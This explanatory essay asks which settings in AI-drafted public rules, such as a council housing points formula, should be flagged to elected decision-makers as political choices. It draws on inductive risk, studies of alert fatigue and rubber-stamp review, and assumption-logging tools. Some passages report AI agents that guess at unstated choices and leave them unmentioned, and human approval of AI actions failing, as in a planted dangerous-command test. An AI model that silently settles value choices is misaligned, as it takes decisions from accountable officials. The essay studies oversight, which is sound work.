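# Deciding Which Technical Parameters an AI Should Flag as Political Choices

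## What a flag is for and the two ways it can fail

Public authorities have begun to use AI systems to draft rules, build statistical models and work out who gets a service. Each job involves choosing many small settings, most of which interest nobody outside the office. A few involve questions that citizens or their representatives would want to decide themselves. Flagging means identifying those few and referring them to someone entitled to decide.

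In an invented case, a city council has more applicants for social housing than homes, and it asks an AI system to draft a points formula. Applicants get points for need, and whoever has the most gets the next suitable home. The council's instructions fill one page, and the finished formula contains about 300 settings that they don't mention. For example, the AI has chosen whether to round half-points up or down, how to treat an applicant whose date of birth is missing, the minimum size of a bedroom, and how many points a year on the waiting list earns compared with a disability.

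Each of the 300 is a technical parameter, meaning any number, threshold, definition, data rule or method that a person or a system fixes while building an analysis or an automated decision system. One family has waited eight and a half years for a home. Another applicant, a man who uses a wheelchair, has waited exactly two years and gets 12 points for his disability. If each completed year of waiting earns one point, he leads by 14 to 8. If it earns three, the family leads by 24 to 18. Neither weight is a mistake. People who think time spent waiting should matter will want the higher weight, and people who think homes should go to whoever needs them most will want the lower one. The weight is therefore a political choice, meaning a choice among defensible options on which people's values or interests conflict, and for which a public authority should therefore answer.

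A flag is a notice that presents one parameter to a decision-maker as a choice and lists the alternatives. Here it might give the weight in the draft, other weights a reasonable council could adopt, and the number of disabled applicants who would move up or down the list under each. The decision-maker is the official, elected body or public entitled to make the choice, which in this case probably means the elected councillors rather than the manager who ordered the software. A miss is a political choice that nobody flagged, as when the AI sets the weight at three and never mentions it. If the AI sends the councillors a notice about the format of postcodes, it has raised a false alarm, which is a flag on a parameter that did not need their attention.

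How a parameter looks is a poor guide to which of these errors is likely. Suppose each completed year earns two points, so that the family and the man now tie at 16. If the extra months also count, the family has 17 points and gets the home. The outcome therefore depends on a rule about part-years, which most people would consider an administrative detail.

### Technical and political at once

A parameter can be technical, because it is part of a calculation, and also political, because of what depends on it. Real housing schemes contain many examples. The Northern Ireland Housing Executive, a public housing body, gives two points a year for waiting, up to 10, but only after two years on the list and only to people who have other points. Difficulty with walking, stairs and steps can earn 32, so no length of wait can, on its own, make up for the most severe mobility problems. Housing Rights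 (2026), a housing advice organisation, publishes a breakdown of the 32 points, in which someone who has difficulty climbing the stairs to the toilet gets six points and someone who depends on others to do it gets eight.

Politicians openly disputed one number in that scheme. Applicants at risk of serious attack on certain grounds, including terrorist, racial and sectarian ones, used to get 200 "intimidation points", while homelessness could add 70. In January 2025, the communities minister, Gordon Lyons, told the Northern Ireland Assembly that the 200 points would go, according to 4NI's *Housing Points Change To 'Level the Playing Field for Victims of Violence'* (2025). He complained that victims of terrorism got more points than victims of domestic abuse, BBC News' *Intimidation victims will not receive priority housing points* reports. Gerry Carroll, a member of the Assembly, objected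 that removing the points would put lives at risk, and wanted to extend them to all victims of intimidation instead. The two disagreed about whom the formula should favour, not about how it worked. The points ended on 1 April 2025, as the Northern Ireland Housing Executive's *How we allocate accommodation* confirms.

The minister was also clearly accountable for the change. The Northern Ireland Housing Executive's *Housing Selection Scheme Rules* cite a law that requires the Executive to allocate homes under a scheme approved by a government department. An AI that drafted such a scheme and chose 200, 70 or nothing would be making a decision that belongs to the minister.

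### The argument from inductive risk

Housing points are plainly about priorities, but philosophers of science have a well-known argument that values also enter work that looks purely factual. It concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies one. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has therefore judged the evidence "strong enough", and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but needs less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. The standards differ because of a moral judgement about deaths and faulty buckles,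 not because of the quality of the evidence.

Rudner placed this judgement at the end of an inquiry, when scientists accept a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found it at every stage. She examined research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. Calling borderline cases harmless risks weak regulation and damage to public health, while calling them cancerous risks needless costs for industry. Scientists later had to choose between a model with a safe dose and one without, and the data fitted both. Countries that assumed a safe dose set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.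 An official who saw only the final limit would not have known that scientists had made these choices.

The same trade-off appears wherever a system sorts people into two groups. In an invented example, a benefits agency has 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent. A model gives each claim a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the agency stops payment on every claim that scores above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants wrongly accused | Claims handled correctly |
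|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 600 | 400 | 900 | 98.7% |
| 60 | 800 | 200 | 3,500 | 96.3% |
| None (stop no payments) | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 catches 200 more frauds and accuses 2,600 more honest people, or 13 for every extra fraud caught. If a missed fraud costs £5,000, the change saves £1 million. It is worth making only if each wrongful accusation does less than about £385 of harm. The data don't include a figure for that harm, so someone has to decide how bad it is to leave an honest person without rent money while the agency checks.

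Asking for the most accurate system does not avoid this. The most accurate policy in the table is to stop no payments, because accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally bad, and there are far more honest claimants than fraudsters. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy, as data scientists define it, is not always the best measure of good decisions from a policy perspective. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that whoever builds a binary classifier has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and that this requires a social value judgement because the available data do not determine the model.

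The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide. In his example, which Karaca retells, a doctor is about to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet is about to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know the probability that the vaccine is free of active virus, but they may reasonably act on it differently. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection. He wrote that to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

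Philosophers still dispute how much of the argument survives. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), tests it on an idealised perfect scientist and concludes that it does not show that she must make value judgements in any way that undermines the ideal of value-free science, though it does show that she sometimes should. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policy makers, because practical necessity forces them to make such judgements. The council's AI is much closer to Steele's adviser than to Dressel's ideal scientist, since a formula will not run until every setting has a value. Still, Jeffrey's division of labour is a fair description of a flag. The AI supplies the evidence on one parameter and someone with the authority supplies the judgement, but no council can go through that process 300 times.

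### Known facts, uncertain facts and values

The AI need not flag every parameter, because parameters differ in what it would take to get them right. Some are known facts, such as the number of square feet in a square metre. The AI should look these up, and flagging them wastes everybody's time. Others are uncertain facts, such as how many applicants will need a ground-floor flat in the next five years, or how often a doctor's letter overstates a difficulty. More evidence would help, but until it arrives the AI has to lean towards one error or the other, so inductive risk applies. Others are choices of values, such as how much a year of waiting should count against a disability. The councillors could disagree about that even if they knew everything about every applicant.

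The limits the philosophers put on the argument match this sorting fairly well. Douglas sees little point in weighing the consequences of error when there is almost no chance of error, and no need to when a wrong choice affects nothing outside the research. Dressel restricts the argument to choices that are uncertain, unavoidable and momentous, meaning that they could affect things people care about outside science. Most of the council's 300 parameters would fail at least one of these conditions.

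Real parameters rarely belong to only one kind. In the Housing Rights list, a room of 3.7 to 6.5 square metres is a box room, fit for one child under seven. A family gets 10 points for each bedroom it lacks, so where the line falls can change its score. The size of the room is a measurable fact. Whether an eight-year-old does worse in a room that small is an uncertain fact. Whether a city short of homes owes that child a bigger room is a question of values. A good flag separates these parts. An AI that files the figure under "building standards" will miss the question of values, and one that presents the whole figure as a matter of opinion will discard evidence that the councillors could use.

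### Why following instructions does not settle it

All of this can happen when the AI follows its instructions. The council asked for a formula that puts need first. Weights of one point a year and three points a year are both consistent with that instruction, and the AI has to pick a weight to deliver a working formula. More detailed instructions would help a little, but to specify all 300 parameters, the council would have to write the formula itself.

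Two experiments offer indirect evidence of how AI systems handle such gaps, though neither involved public rules. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague instructions for routine software operations and found that they mostly guessed and carried on. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often left them out. One example is a travel plan based on the unstated assumption that the traveller has a car. A user who gets an answer like that cannot tell from the text that there was a choice.

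The same problem is worse in data analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that agents analysing data do more than execute a fixed plan, and that they make selective choice of an analysis easier and harder to notice. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) adds that the beliefs guiding an agent's choices rarely appear in the decision record.

Governments are already working this way, or planning to. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the system could handle 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and one employee came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread. Proofreading catches errors, but it is a bad way to discover that a sound-looking threshold had two equally sound alternatives. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*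 (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a more modest use, a British tool that sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours. Even there, a person or the software decided how broad a theme should be, and that choice determined which complaints stood out.

Dressel argues that this matters for democracy because, when people rely on experts whose values have shaped the findings, those values can narrow people's options without their consent. Human sign-off does not by itself supply that consent. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when the machine provides the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. A flag is meant to give at least the alternatives back to the decision-maker.

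### The selection problem

The council could demand a flag on all 300 parameters. No political choice would go unflagged, but the councillors would very likely approve all 300 unread, since people take less care over each warning as warnings multiply. If the council asked for only three flags, the AI would settle most of the political choices without the councillors seeing them. Those choices can lead to complaints later. In Australia, a tool that became mandatory in November 2025 sets the funding class of people who need aged care, and human assessors could not override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that by July 2026 a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review. The requests do not prove that any particular parameter was wrong, but reviewing decisions afterwards is a slow and unpleasant way to find out what a formula contains.

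Choosing which parameters to flag is therefore a threshold problem, like the fraud example. A lower bar means fewer misses and more false alarms, and where to put it depends on which error is worse. But the same councillors have one afternoon to review all the flags, so too many false alarms also cause misses, because the councillors won't get to some of the choices the AI correctly flagged.

The AI needs to estimate political salience, the degree to which a parameter deserves a decision-maker's attention as a political choice. Three criteria bear on it. Outcome sensitivity is how much the result or the recommended decision changes when a parameter moves across its defensible range. Distributive impact is how a parameter shifts benefits, burdens or errors between groups, even if the total stays the same. Public contestation is actual or foreseeable public disagreement about how to make the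 choice. The waiting-time weight would probably score high on all three, but other parameters can score high on one and low on another. A rounding rule might reorder hundreds of applicants without favouring any group, and a rule on whether an unmarried couple counts as one household might change the allocation of very few homes and still cause widespread public disagreement.

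## Why flagging everything leads to approval without review

If the council's AI flags all 300 parameters, the councillors have to work through a long queue in which almost every item is fine. Software developers already do this kind of work when they use Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands on a developer's computer, and a developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them.

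Most commands are harmless, so that figure doesn't show carelessness. To find out what happens when a command is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

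The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alert fatigue, in which people read each warning less carefully as warnings multiply. But about five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure. It may not explain the whole fall either, because someone who clicks without reading reaches the fiftieth request sooner than a careful reader does, and Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

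Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan outlining what it intends to do, and they reject 39% of plans. The comparison is loose, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a developer can reject a safe plan because she wants something else. Still, people who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do object to a proposal they have an opinion about.

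Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check as its product's default, so it had an interest in making human reviewers look bad. The testers also weren't risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than developers are at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real, though he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks. Users' settings also point to this fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the permission requests off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

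### Drug alerts and official notices

Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact or a patient has a recorded allergy, and doctors can override the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92%). That is near the top of the usual range. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites rates of up to 90% and lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes.

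A high override rate does not prove that the number of alerts is to blame. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to examine whether they were less likely to accept alerts when they received more. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. On that pattern, a clinician who accepted 30 reminders in every 100 would accept 21 with one more per visit and 10 with three more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug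 alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall.

The study did not assign reminders to clinicians at random, and sicker patients set off more of them, though Ancker and colleagues adjusted for that. They also acknowledge an influential earlier review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Differences in software and patients between hospitals could have hidden a real effect in that comparison. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that the 30% figure applies to every reader and every warning.

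More recent evidence comes from monitors that track hospital patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, covers 48 studies of alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four reported a mixture. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Some staff deliberately disabled the alarms, much as Claude Code's users turned off the permission requests.

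Doctors don't ignore every kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of these alerts (1,479 of 2,361), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Their response varied with the patient's history. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had used such a drug before and 96% of the rest. The alerts were few, and each gave the doctor a fact about one patient that the doctor may well not have known.

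Of the clinical studies, the one most relevant to councillors tested how well health workers remembered official notices. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) sent quarterly messages to health workers in King County, Washington, and telephoned five to ten days later to ask what each message had been about. Each extra message per week from the local public health department was associated with 41% lower odds of remembering the topic, enough to lower a 60% chance of remembering to about 47%. The study randomly assigned people to get its messages by email, fax or text, but it did not control how many other notices they received, so people who received more may have differed in other ways. The interviewers also asked about a topic that no message had covered. Of the people who recognised the real topic only after prompting, 28% said they remembered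 the fake one too.

### Clerks who rarely overruled the computer

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring officials to review the decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Reviewers tend to defer to the software, and overruling it does not always improve the decision. American judges, for example, often depart from an algorithm's advice, but usually for the worse. Green argues that these policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for harm. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

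Reviewers may rarely intervene, as Poland's job centres show. From 2014, the centres used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third group, roughly a third of the total, could get almost no help. The computer proposed a group, and a counsellor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report early ministry data in which counsellors changed the group in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also cites early statistics, which put the figure at just under one in 100. A later estimate is higher, though still below 4%.

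This looks like ritual approval, or formal consent given without examination, but the counsellors were not simply indifferent. Almost half had changed a classification at least once. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and used less visible ways around it. For example, the questionnaire had no option for homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" as a homeless person's obstacle to finding work. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third group whatever the score. The 0.58% therefore measures open disagreement and misses the judgements counsellors made while filling in the form.

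Reviewing cases one by one also gave counsellors no say in the system's most political numbers. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which by their own estimate would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. A counsellor could have checked all her cases carefully without learning that anyone had made this choice.

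### Why people stop checking

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest asking whether the person in charge has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest a machine's proposals. Having one of these does not make up for lacking another, so the cause of careless approval depends on which are missing.

Habituation is the most familiar cause. People who give the same response often enough begin to give it without thinking. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. The evidence that habituation builds up over months is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no pattern of decline in responses, but they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trial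 recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

When real problems are rare, even a reader who has formed no habit can miss them. Suppose only six of the council's 300 flags concern political choices. A councillor who opens one at random has a 98% chance of finding nothing she needs to decide. If each flag takes ten minutes to read properly, reading them all will take her 50 hours, or more than eight hours for each political choice she finds, so skimming is fairly sensible. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, perhaps because they too had little reason to expect one.

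Reviewers may also have too little time to consider each case. Polish job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Green says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that the people who review bans on Gmail accounts also have many cases and a tight schedule. A warning can also arrive at the wrong moment. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment.

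The number of items people must review in one sitting may matter more than how busy they are overall. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who got more reminders per visit were less likely to accept them, but clinicians who saw more patients were not. If the councillors' afternoon lasts four hours, they have 48 seconds for each of the 300 flags, including any discussion.

Counsellors in Poland also risked blame for overriding the software, a problem that more time would not have solved. To change a classification, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. Accepting the computer's classification required no explanation. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. If only disagreement can get a person into trouble, she will tend to agree. The council's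 housing manager has a similar incentive. If he changes the AI's weight for waiting time, he is responsible for whoever loses a home as a result, but if he leaves it alone, he can blame the software. Cutting the number of flags from 300 to ten would give him more time to consider each one, but he would still have this incentive to approve the AI's choices.

### When a high approval rate is correct

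The developers who approve 97% of requests may be reviewing them well. If 97% of requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer would approve that share.

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. Anna reads them all and refuses the ten dangerous ones, along with 20 that are safe but not what she wanted. Ben reads none of them and refuses 30 at random, whenever the interruptions annoy him. All 30 happen to be harmless, so he approves all ten dangerous requests. Both reviewers have a 97% approval rate, because the rate counts how many requests they refused, not whether they should have refused them.

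A planted case helps show whether reviewers check what they approve, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. Anna would catch the planted command, and Ben almost certainly would not. Anthropic's testers caught it 13.6% of the time, a result that doesn't depend on how many of the other requests were harmless. The test covered one obvious danger in an artificial setting, so the rate for real developers could be higher or lower. But it rules out checking as the reason these testers approved nearly everything.

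The objection is stronger against the figures on drug alerts. In the Saudi hospital, doctors' most common reasons for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%), so by their own account they were following its advice. Ancker and colleagues accept that overrides are often justified, though some lead to serious harm when clinicians miss important information. An override rate of 92% could therefore reflect good or bad medicine, and only a review of the individual cases can show which.

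The evidence from the Polish job centres is indirect, because nobody planted false classifications there. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% of them wanted the system changed. The state audit office found that the system could lead to discrimination. It is hard to believe that staff with such a low opinion of the system examined its answers and sincerely agreed with more than 99% of them, even though a counsellor can think a tool useless in general and still agree with it in a particular case.

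### From dangerous commands to political choices

Councillors who approve whatever weight the AI proposes for waiting time in the council's formula let it make a choice that was theirs. They haven't missed an error, because no weight is the right answer in the way that refusing is the right answer to a dangerous command. They also won't be able to tell from the results that they gave up the choice. A doctor who dismisses a warning about two drugs may see the patient fall ill, but a council that approves three points a year without review will see homes go to families who have waited a long time, as its rules now require.

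The causes of inattention apply even when there is no right answer. Forty-eight seconds is too short to weigh disability against waiting, just as it is too short to check a complicated command, and blame may matter even more in politics than in a job centre. But none of these studies involved elected politicians working through parameters. A flag with three alternatives takes longer to read than a shell command, and the councillors would face 300 flags once rather than thousands every year. It is reasonable to expect their care to decline as the flags multiply, but not to assume a 13.6% catch rate.

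Councillors could also do better than developers. Developers who reject a plan are presumably often expressing a preference about what to build, and a political choice is more like that than like a safety check. A council also has several readers. If ten councillors each had the testers' 13.6% chance of noticing a problem, and each read independently, there would be a 77% chance that at least one noticed it. Real councillors don't read independently, and each may assume that a colleague has done the reading. But opposition members have a motive to look for problems that a developer working alone does not.

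A council could test whether its members are really reviewing flagged choices, even when there is no right answer to check them against. It could give a randomly chosen half of its members a draft that awards one point for each year of waiting, and the other half a draft that awards three, with the same alternatives listed in both. If each half approves the number it received, the approvals reflect the AI's default and are very little evidence of what the councillors want. If both halves debate the number and reach a similar weight, the flag has led them to consider the choice for themselves.

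When a council approves flagged parameters without reading them, the public can be worse off than if the AI had failed to flag them. If nobody flagged a weight in a formula, a councillor who discovers it later can truthfully say that the council never considered it, and ask for a vote. If the weight was one of 300 unread approvals, the minutes record that the council did consider it. If a man in a wheelchair then challenges the formula, the council's lawyers can reply that his elected representatives chose it.

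## Listing the choices before judging them

A council that wants ten good flags instead of 300 still needs the full list of 300 parameters to choose from, because a parameter missing from the list can't be flagged. In a real project, someone has to make this list first.

Listing the choices is hard because people make many of them without noticing. Kloprogge and Van der Sluijs (2002), in *Choice processes in modelling for policy support*, interviewed 19 people who build models of environmental and social problems, and identified four steps in making a choice. The modeller realises that an issue calls for a choice, lists the options, picks one and later checks whether it was right. If she neglects an issue at the first step, she never takes the other three. Even if she sees the choice, she may list only the options that are common in her field or that fit her values. If the council's AI copies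 three points a year from another city's scheme, it may skip the first step and so have no alternatives to report.

### Reconstructing a calculation by hand

Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, developed a procedure for finding the assumptions behind a forecast. They tested it on two indicators from a Dutch environmental outlook published in 2000: the change in the length of the growing season and the number of deaths and hospital admissions due to ozone.

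Each indicator was the result of a chain of calculations. For ozone, analysts started with scenarios for population and the economy, then calculated emissions, ozone levels, the number of people exposed, and finally deaths and hospital admissions. Kloprogge and colleagues rebuilt both chains from interviews, background reports and a database of who had passed what information to whom. They listed every assumption they found, including ones the analysts had never written down. For example, the analysts had used weather data from the worst year for ozone, which implied that the worst future weather would be like the worst weather now.

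Experts, some of whom had worked on the outlook, then spent four hours in a workshop correcting the lists and ranking the assumptions. The growing-season list went from 19 assumptions to 23, and the ozone list from 18 to 25. The growing-season group chose seven assumptions as the most important. Three of those seven had come up only in the workshop, even though the researchers had already studied the documents and interviewed the analysts.

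The ranking depended heavily on procedure. Each expert was supposed to rank the seven most important assumptions, giving seven points to the first and one to the last, and the group would add up the points. The growing-season experts found this too hard with the information they had, so they discussed the assumptions together and kept the top seven. The ozone group kept every assumption that at least one expert had picked, which left 14. Kloprogge and colleagues concluded that it is better not to fix the number of assumptions in advance.

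The experts then scored each important assumption from 0 to 2 on six criteria:

- how little practical limits, such as a lack of time or data, had influenced it
- how plausible it was
- how few alternatives there were
- how many other analysts would have made it
- how many stakeholders would have made it
- how little it depended on the analyst's own views and interests

A low average meant that values could have greatly influenced the assumption. Kloprogge and colleagues called such an assumption a weak link if it also strongly influenced the result. One weak link was the choice of climate model. Another was the assumption that the length of the growing season was worth reporting at all, which is easy to overlook because it comes before any calculation.

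Averaging the scores can hide a political choice, because an assumption that scored 0 for agreement among stakeholders and 2 on everything else would average about 1.7 and look safe. The experts also found agreement among stakeholders hard to score, sometimes because the answer depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, now uses a five-point scale, which allows finer scores but doesn't help an expert who has no idea what stakeholders would say. Kloprogge and colleagues suggest involving stakeholders directly, and they prefer that analysts list assumptions as they work instead of having someone reconstruct them later.

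### Keeping a log from the start

*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, already gives British government analysts instructions for keeping such a list. An assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and give the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. A separate decisions log should cover the same points, except for effect and reliability. In the housing case, if the AI files the weight for waiting time as a decision, it can therefore complete the log without working out the weight's effect.

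The *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for government analysts, divides the assumptions log into more detailed columns. The table below shows the main columns as rows, with invented entries for two of the council's parameters. The last row is an addition, because neither log has a column for the options the analyst rejected.

| Column in the log | Waiting time | Missing date of birth |
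|---|---|---|
| ID | A-041 | A-112 |
| Depends on | A-042 (whether part-years count) | None |
| Location | Points formula, line 88 | Data cleaning, line 23 |
| Description | Each completed year on the list earns three points | An applicant with no date of birth on file gets no points for age |
| Basis | The council wants need to come first but gave no weight | Most applicants whose age is known are too young for these points |
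| Value | 3 | 0 |
| Range | 1 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| Quality of the evidence | Not applicable | Amber |
| Sensitivity | High | Low |
| Reviewed by | Nobody yet | Housing data officer |
| *Options rejected* | One point; two points; a limit on the total | Ask the applicant; award the average |

Analysts are supposed to rate the quality of each assumption red, amber or green. The rating works for the missing date of birth, which is an uncertain fact, but not for the weight, which is a value judgment. If the AI rated the weight green because many other councils use it, a political choice would look like a well-supported fact.

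### Building the list from code

A log depends on its author noticing each choice, but an AI that writes code also leaves a record of what it did. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that uses this record. The system takes many analyses of the same question, each with code and a written report, and has Claude models find the choices in them without a list of what to look for.

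The system first has a model assign every line of code either to a passage that carries out a decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing charts. If the model leaves a line out, the system rejects the answer and prompts the model again. The system divides the report into claims in a similar way, then links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no matching claim is a silent decision, one that the analyst made in the code but did not mention in the report.

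Analysts rarely describe the same action in the same words, so the system next merges equivalent actions into options. Two actions count as the same option if swapping one for the other would not change the analysis. In the housing formula, "exclude applicants under 18" and "keep applicants aged 18 or over" would be one option. When it is unclear whether two actions are equivalent, the model keeps them separate, because a mistaken merge would make analysts who did different things appear to agree.

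Finally, the system groups rival options into forks, which are points where an analyst must choose one of several options. Two options are rivals if a competent analyst could not use both in the same script. For example, one point and three points per year of waiting belong to the same fork because a formula cannot award both for the same year. Whether to count part-years is a separate fork, since a formula can do so while awarding three points a year. The system also checks its groups against the code and separates any supposed rivals that appear together in at least two analyses.

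The system refers questions it cannot settle to the person in charge. Its display shows which forks account for most of the variation in results, but hides which option would push a result up or down. Balaji and colleagues want reviewers to check that the forks are correct, not to look for the option that gives the answer they prefer.

### What the system found in 223 analyses

Balaji and colleagues tested the system on the question of whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. In a 2018 project, 29 teams had analysed the same data on this question and reported odds ratios from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. Balaji and colleagues combined scripts from 19 of those human teams with 204 analyses by AI agents.

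The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decision points, or about 18 each, which the system merged into 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues called 17 forks "pivotal", meaning both common and disputed. Each appeared in at least 25% of the analyses and had an effective number of options above 1.5. That number is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares. An even split between two options gives 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2.

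The formula for whether a fork is "disputed" treats not reaching the fork as one of the options. If half the analysts skip a step and the other half all do it the same way, the fork scores 2. This may help explain why 17 of the 18 forks that were common enough also counted as disputed. Analysts can really disagree about whether to take a step, but that is different from disagreeing about how to take it.

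The list varies somewhat from run to run, with between about 281 and 317 forks found on identical input. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses reached in one run appeared in the other. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that some forks combined the choice of which variables to include with the choice of how to transform them. The study covers only one dataset, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work on a housing formula.

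The council's main difficulty is that a single draft shows only one option at each point, and the alternatives appear only in other drafts. The council could have the AI write the formula 50 times from scratch and compare the results. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, so comparing 50 drafts might cost about $180, plus the cost of writing them.

Even then, the comparison would miss any choice that all 50 drafts made the same way. If every draft treated an unmarried couple as one household, the list would not show that the council could do otherwise. Varying the instructions might help. The AI agents in the football study had different personas, from neutral ones to ones told to find as much support for the hypothesis as possible. The council could similarly ask for some drafts that favour people who have waited a long time and others that favour people with disabilities.

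### Why reports and checklists miss choices

Around 7% to 9% of the decisions in the football analyses were silent. That rate roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the model that read the code and the report from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet. They do not know which model was more accurate.

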